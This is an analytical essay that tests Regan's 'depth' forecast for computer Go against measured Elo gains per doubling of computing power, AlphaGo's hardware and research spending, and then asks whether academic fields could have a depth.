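- In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote him as an example of how hard the game looked.
- In the same year, computer Go enthusiasts made guesses so optimistic that John Tromp, a researcher and roughly 1 dan player, offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet, and $1,000, by four games to none, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* recounts.
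- Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought shortly before AlphaGo that beating the top players would take about another decade.
- At a conference about a year before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led work on poker programs, the same question. Bowling's answer was five years at most.

Hut's guess and Regan's calculation differ by a single year, although Hut used no class counts.

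### How much computing power a class takes

Regan's forecast has three parts. If a program is N classes below the champion, each class takes k doublings of computing power, and computing power doubles g times a year, then

years needed = N · k / g

Regan used 11 classes, 4 doublings of computing power per class and half a doubling a year. He got the 4 by dividing a 200-point class by 50 points per doubling, and his newer figure of 30 points would make it nearly 7. Moving up a class would therefore take between 16 and about 100 times as much computing power.

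Measured values of k vary a great deal. In the table, a class is 191 points.

| Programs | Elo points per doubling | Doublings per class | Computing power multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Regan's older estimate | 50 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Chess, Regan's newer estimate | 30 | 6.4 | 82 |
| Chess, the Deep Blue team's planning figure | 60 | 3.2 | 9 |
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 | 2.6 | 6 |
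| Stockfish 8, from 1903 to 2860 | 221 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Stockfish 8, from 2860 to 3302 | 58 | 3.3 | 10 |
| AlphaGo on different hardware | 98–150 | 1.3–1.9 | 2.4–3.8 |

The Stockfish figures come from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post that tested the chess program against a copy of itself with half as much time. That copy then played another with half its own time, and so on for twelve halvings. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The individual steps are rough because some matches had only 100 games, but over all twelve halvings the rating fell from 3302 to 1903.

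The table splits these results at 2860, about Kasparov's rating when he lost to Deep Blue. Stockfish gained a class with less than one doubling below that level, but needed more than three above it. Regan took his pace from the years after 1997, when chess programs were already better than every human and each class took more doublings. He then applied it to Go programs, which were still at levels where a class took fewer.

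Thompson and colleagues compared the strength of 104 Go programs with the computing power each program used. Strength rose by 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as the 242 points they found for chess. The similarity is misleading because they converted Go ranks into points on the European scale, where one rank is 100 points. A gain of 246 points is therefore about two and a half ranks. By Ravera's class widths, that is 0.6 of a class among weak players and nearly 2.5 classes among strong ones.

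Their method also attributes to computing power some of the gains that came from better algorithms, since both improved over the same years. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs but only 49% among Go programs, so algorithms probably mattered more in Go.

The commenter who put about ten stones between an unusually bad trained player and the best human also guessed that doubling the size of a neural network was worth about one stone around AlphaZero's strength. Ten stones would then need a network about 1,000 times as large. The top ten ranks contain 9.3 classes by the European formula, so his guess works out to just over one doubling per class. Thompson and colleagues' figure is lower, at about 0.74 ranks per doubling, which implies a factor of nearly 12,000 for ten ranks. But their figure is for doublings of computing power, and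 a network 1,000 times as large usually takes more than 1,000 times as much computing power to train.

### How new methods changed the price

In an experiment cited in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), each extra ply, or move by one side, that a chess program looked ahead added about 200 points, or one class, to its rating. Looking ahead takes far more computation in Go, which has about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess.

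The Go program MoGo shows that computing power could achieve little without the right method. In *2010 Super Computer Go*, Shotwell (2010) interviewed Olivier Teytaud, who helped develop MoGo and later co-wrote the paper that defined depth formally. MoGo already used Monte Carlo tree search and had run on 800 processor cores of a supercomputer, with more than 1,000 times the processing power of Deep Blue. It had once beaten a top professional with a seven-stone head start, but Teytaud thought that seven stones were still too few for a program to win regularly.

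Neural networks then allowed programs to play strong Go on much cheaper computers. In November 2016, Deep Zen Go won a game against Cho Chikun, one of the strongest players of the 1980s, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *Deep Zen Go Wins Game 2; Final Game Tuesday Night* (2016). The program's computer cost $15,000, according to teaching notes from the University of Alberta. Cho won the match two games to one, but he gave the program no head start, whereas a supercomputer had needed one of seven stones six years earlier.

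A new method can also skip several classes at once. The neural network that Regan's reader mentioned beat GnuGo by 3.2 classes, and its developers didn't have to build a program for each class in between. Regan also wrote that humans were comfortably defending a $12,000 prize in Arimaa, a game that gives each player four separate steps per turn and so an enormous number of choices. The prize then had six years left to run, and a program won it in 2015.

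### The effect of research spending

Regan's forecast assumed that chess and Go programs would get faster only as ordinary computers did, but companies can also buy more computers. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. DeepMind's smallest test version of AlphaGo used 48 processors and one graphics chip, and its largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. According to Brundage, the rating rose from about 2200 for the smallest version to well over 3000 for the largest, a gain of more than four classes from hardware alone.

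The smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, so much of AlphaGo's lead came from DeepMind's spending. Brundage suggests that if someone had started the same project 10 or 20 years later, with cheaper hardware, it might have gone from amateur strength to beyond the best humans in a single leap.

Brundage also used this trend to make a forecast before the match with Lee. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo at two seconds a move, and he extrapolated to about five minutes a move, which was closer to match conditions. The result suggested that extra computing alone might bring AlphaGo up to Lee's level, although he warned that the gains might shrink among stronger players.

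Go programs were improving quickly outside DeepMind too. Facebook's program, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), gained two or three ranks within a few months and reached 5 dan on the KGS server. DeepMind's money probably brought the crossing forward by some years, but programs would probably not have stayed at amateur strength for long without it.

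The increase in spending went well beyond Go. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, describes an estimate that the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold in about six years, ending with AlphaGo Zero, and doubled every three and a half months. According to the same AI Impacts article, the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, cheaper computing would explain about a 3- to 30-fold increase over six years, so spending on the largest experiments must have risen roughly 10,000- to 100,000-fold.

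The next table changes Regan's assumptions one at a time, starting from December 2014.

| Assumption changed | Classes left | Doublings per class | Doublings per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | 0.5 | 88 |
| Measure from Go programs' own level, 5 dan | 6.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Computing power grows as it did for Go programs | 6.3 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Doublings per class as in AlphaGo | 6.3 | 1.3–1.9 | 1 | 8–12 |
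| Computing power grows as in the largest AI experiments | 6.3 | 1.3–1.9 | 3.4 | 2.4–3.5 |

AlphaGo actually took 1.2 years to beat Lee and 2.4 to beat Ke. Nobody could have made the last two forecasts in 2014, because the figures for AlphaGo and for the growth of AI experiments came later. The last row is also a rough estimate, since it combines the growth in training with the benefit of extra hardware during play. Still, correcting the number of classes removes fewer than 40 of the 88 years, and most of the rest comes from the computing power needed to gain a class and the growth in computing power.

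### What depth got right

Depth did predict the order in which programs caught up with the best humans at four board games: draughts, chess, shogi and Go. This is also their order from shallowest to deepest in the counts that Regan remembered. In a 2015 notice, JSAI described shogi programs as already level with professionals. The chance of putting four games in the right order by luck is 1 in 24.

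This is plausibly because a program has more levels of play to master in a deeper game, and a method that works at one level may stop working higher up. Go programs needed tree search and then neural networks, while chess programs overtook humans with faster and better-tuned versions of a search method they had used for decades.

But simpler measures than class counts give the same order. A 2008 slide in *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* by Kunihito Hoki (保木), who wrote the shogi program Bonanza, lists the number of possible games as roughly 10^30 for draughts, 10^120 for chess, 10^220 for shogi and 10^360 for Go.

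Comparing the hardware gives better support for depth. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. At their rate for chess, 242 points for every tenfold increase, that is worth 4.9 classes, close to the 5.2 classes by which Go is deeper than chess in the official rating systems. At the same rate, Regan's 14 extra classes would have required about a hundred billion times Deep Blue's computing power.

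The close agreement is probably a coincidence. Thompson and colleagues count each modern chip as equal to 16 of Deep Blue's processors and say the true figure may be much higher. A tenfold error would change the result by 1.3 classes. The amount of hardware needed also depends on when people attempt the match. Thompson and colleagues cite a study according to which a modern chess program would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's power.

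### Do academic fields have a depth?

Regan ends his post by asking whether an academic field could have a depth, measured by how many times a person's productivity must double to reach the frontier. The index of Mérő's book has an entry on the depth of fields, which may refer to something similar.

Researchers don't play matches against each other, so a chain of researchers would need a different fixed way to compare neighbours. Regan suggests that each person be twice as productive as the one below. Alternatively, judges could compare anonymous work by two researchers, who would count as one class apart if the judges preferred the better researcher's work 75% of the time.

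In a few fields, contests can be scored against real-world outcomes. Two weather forecasters could predict tomorrow's temperature, and whoever came closer would win. Thompson and colleagues report that the average error in American three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the 2017 forecasts would beat the 1972 ones about 70% of the time, so forty-five years of progress would amount to only three quarters of a class. If the contest lasted a month and went to whoever won more days, the same progress would amount to about four classes. Longer contests therefore inflate the count, as they do in backgammon.

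Doubling productivity avoids that problem, since someone who proves twice as many theorems in a week also proves twice as many in a year. However, theorems differ in value, so someone would have to decide how many small results equal a large one. The bottom of the chain is even harder to set, because a first-year student produces no research and doubling zero still gives zero. The chain would have to start with the weakest person who produces something, which leaves out the years of study before a first result.
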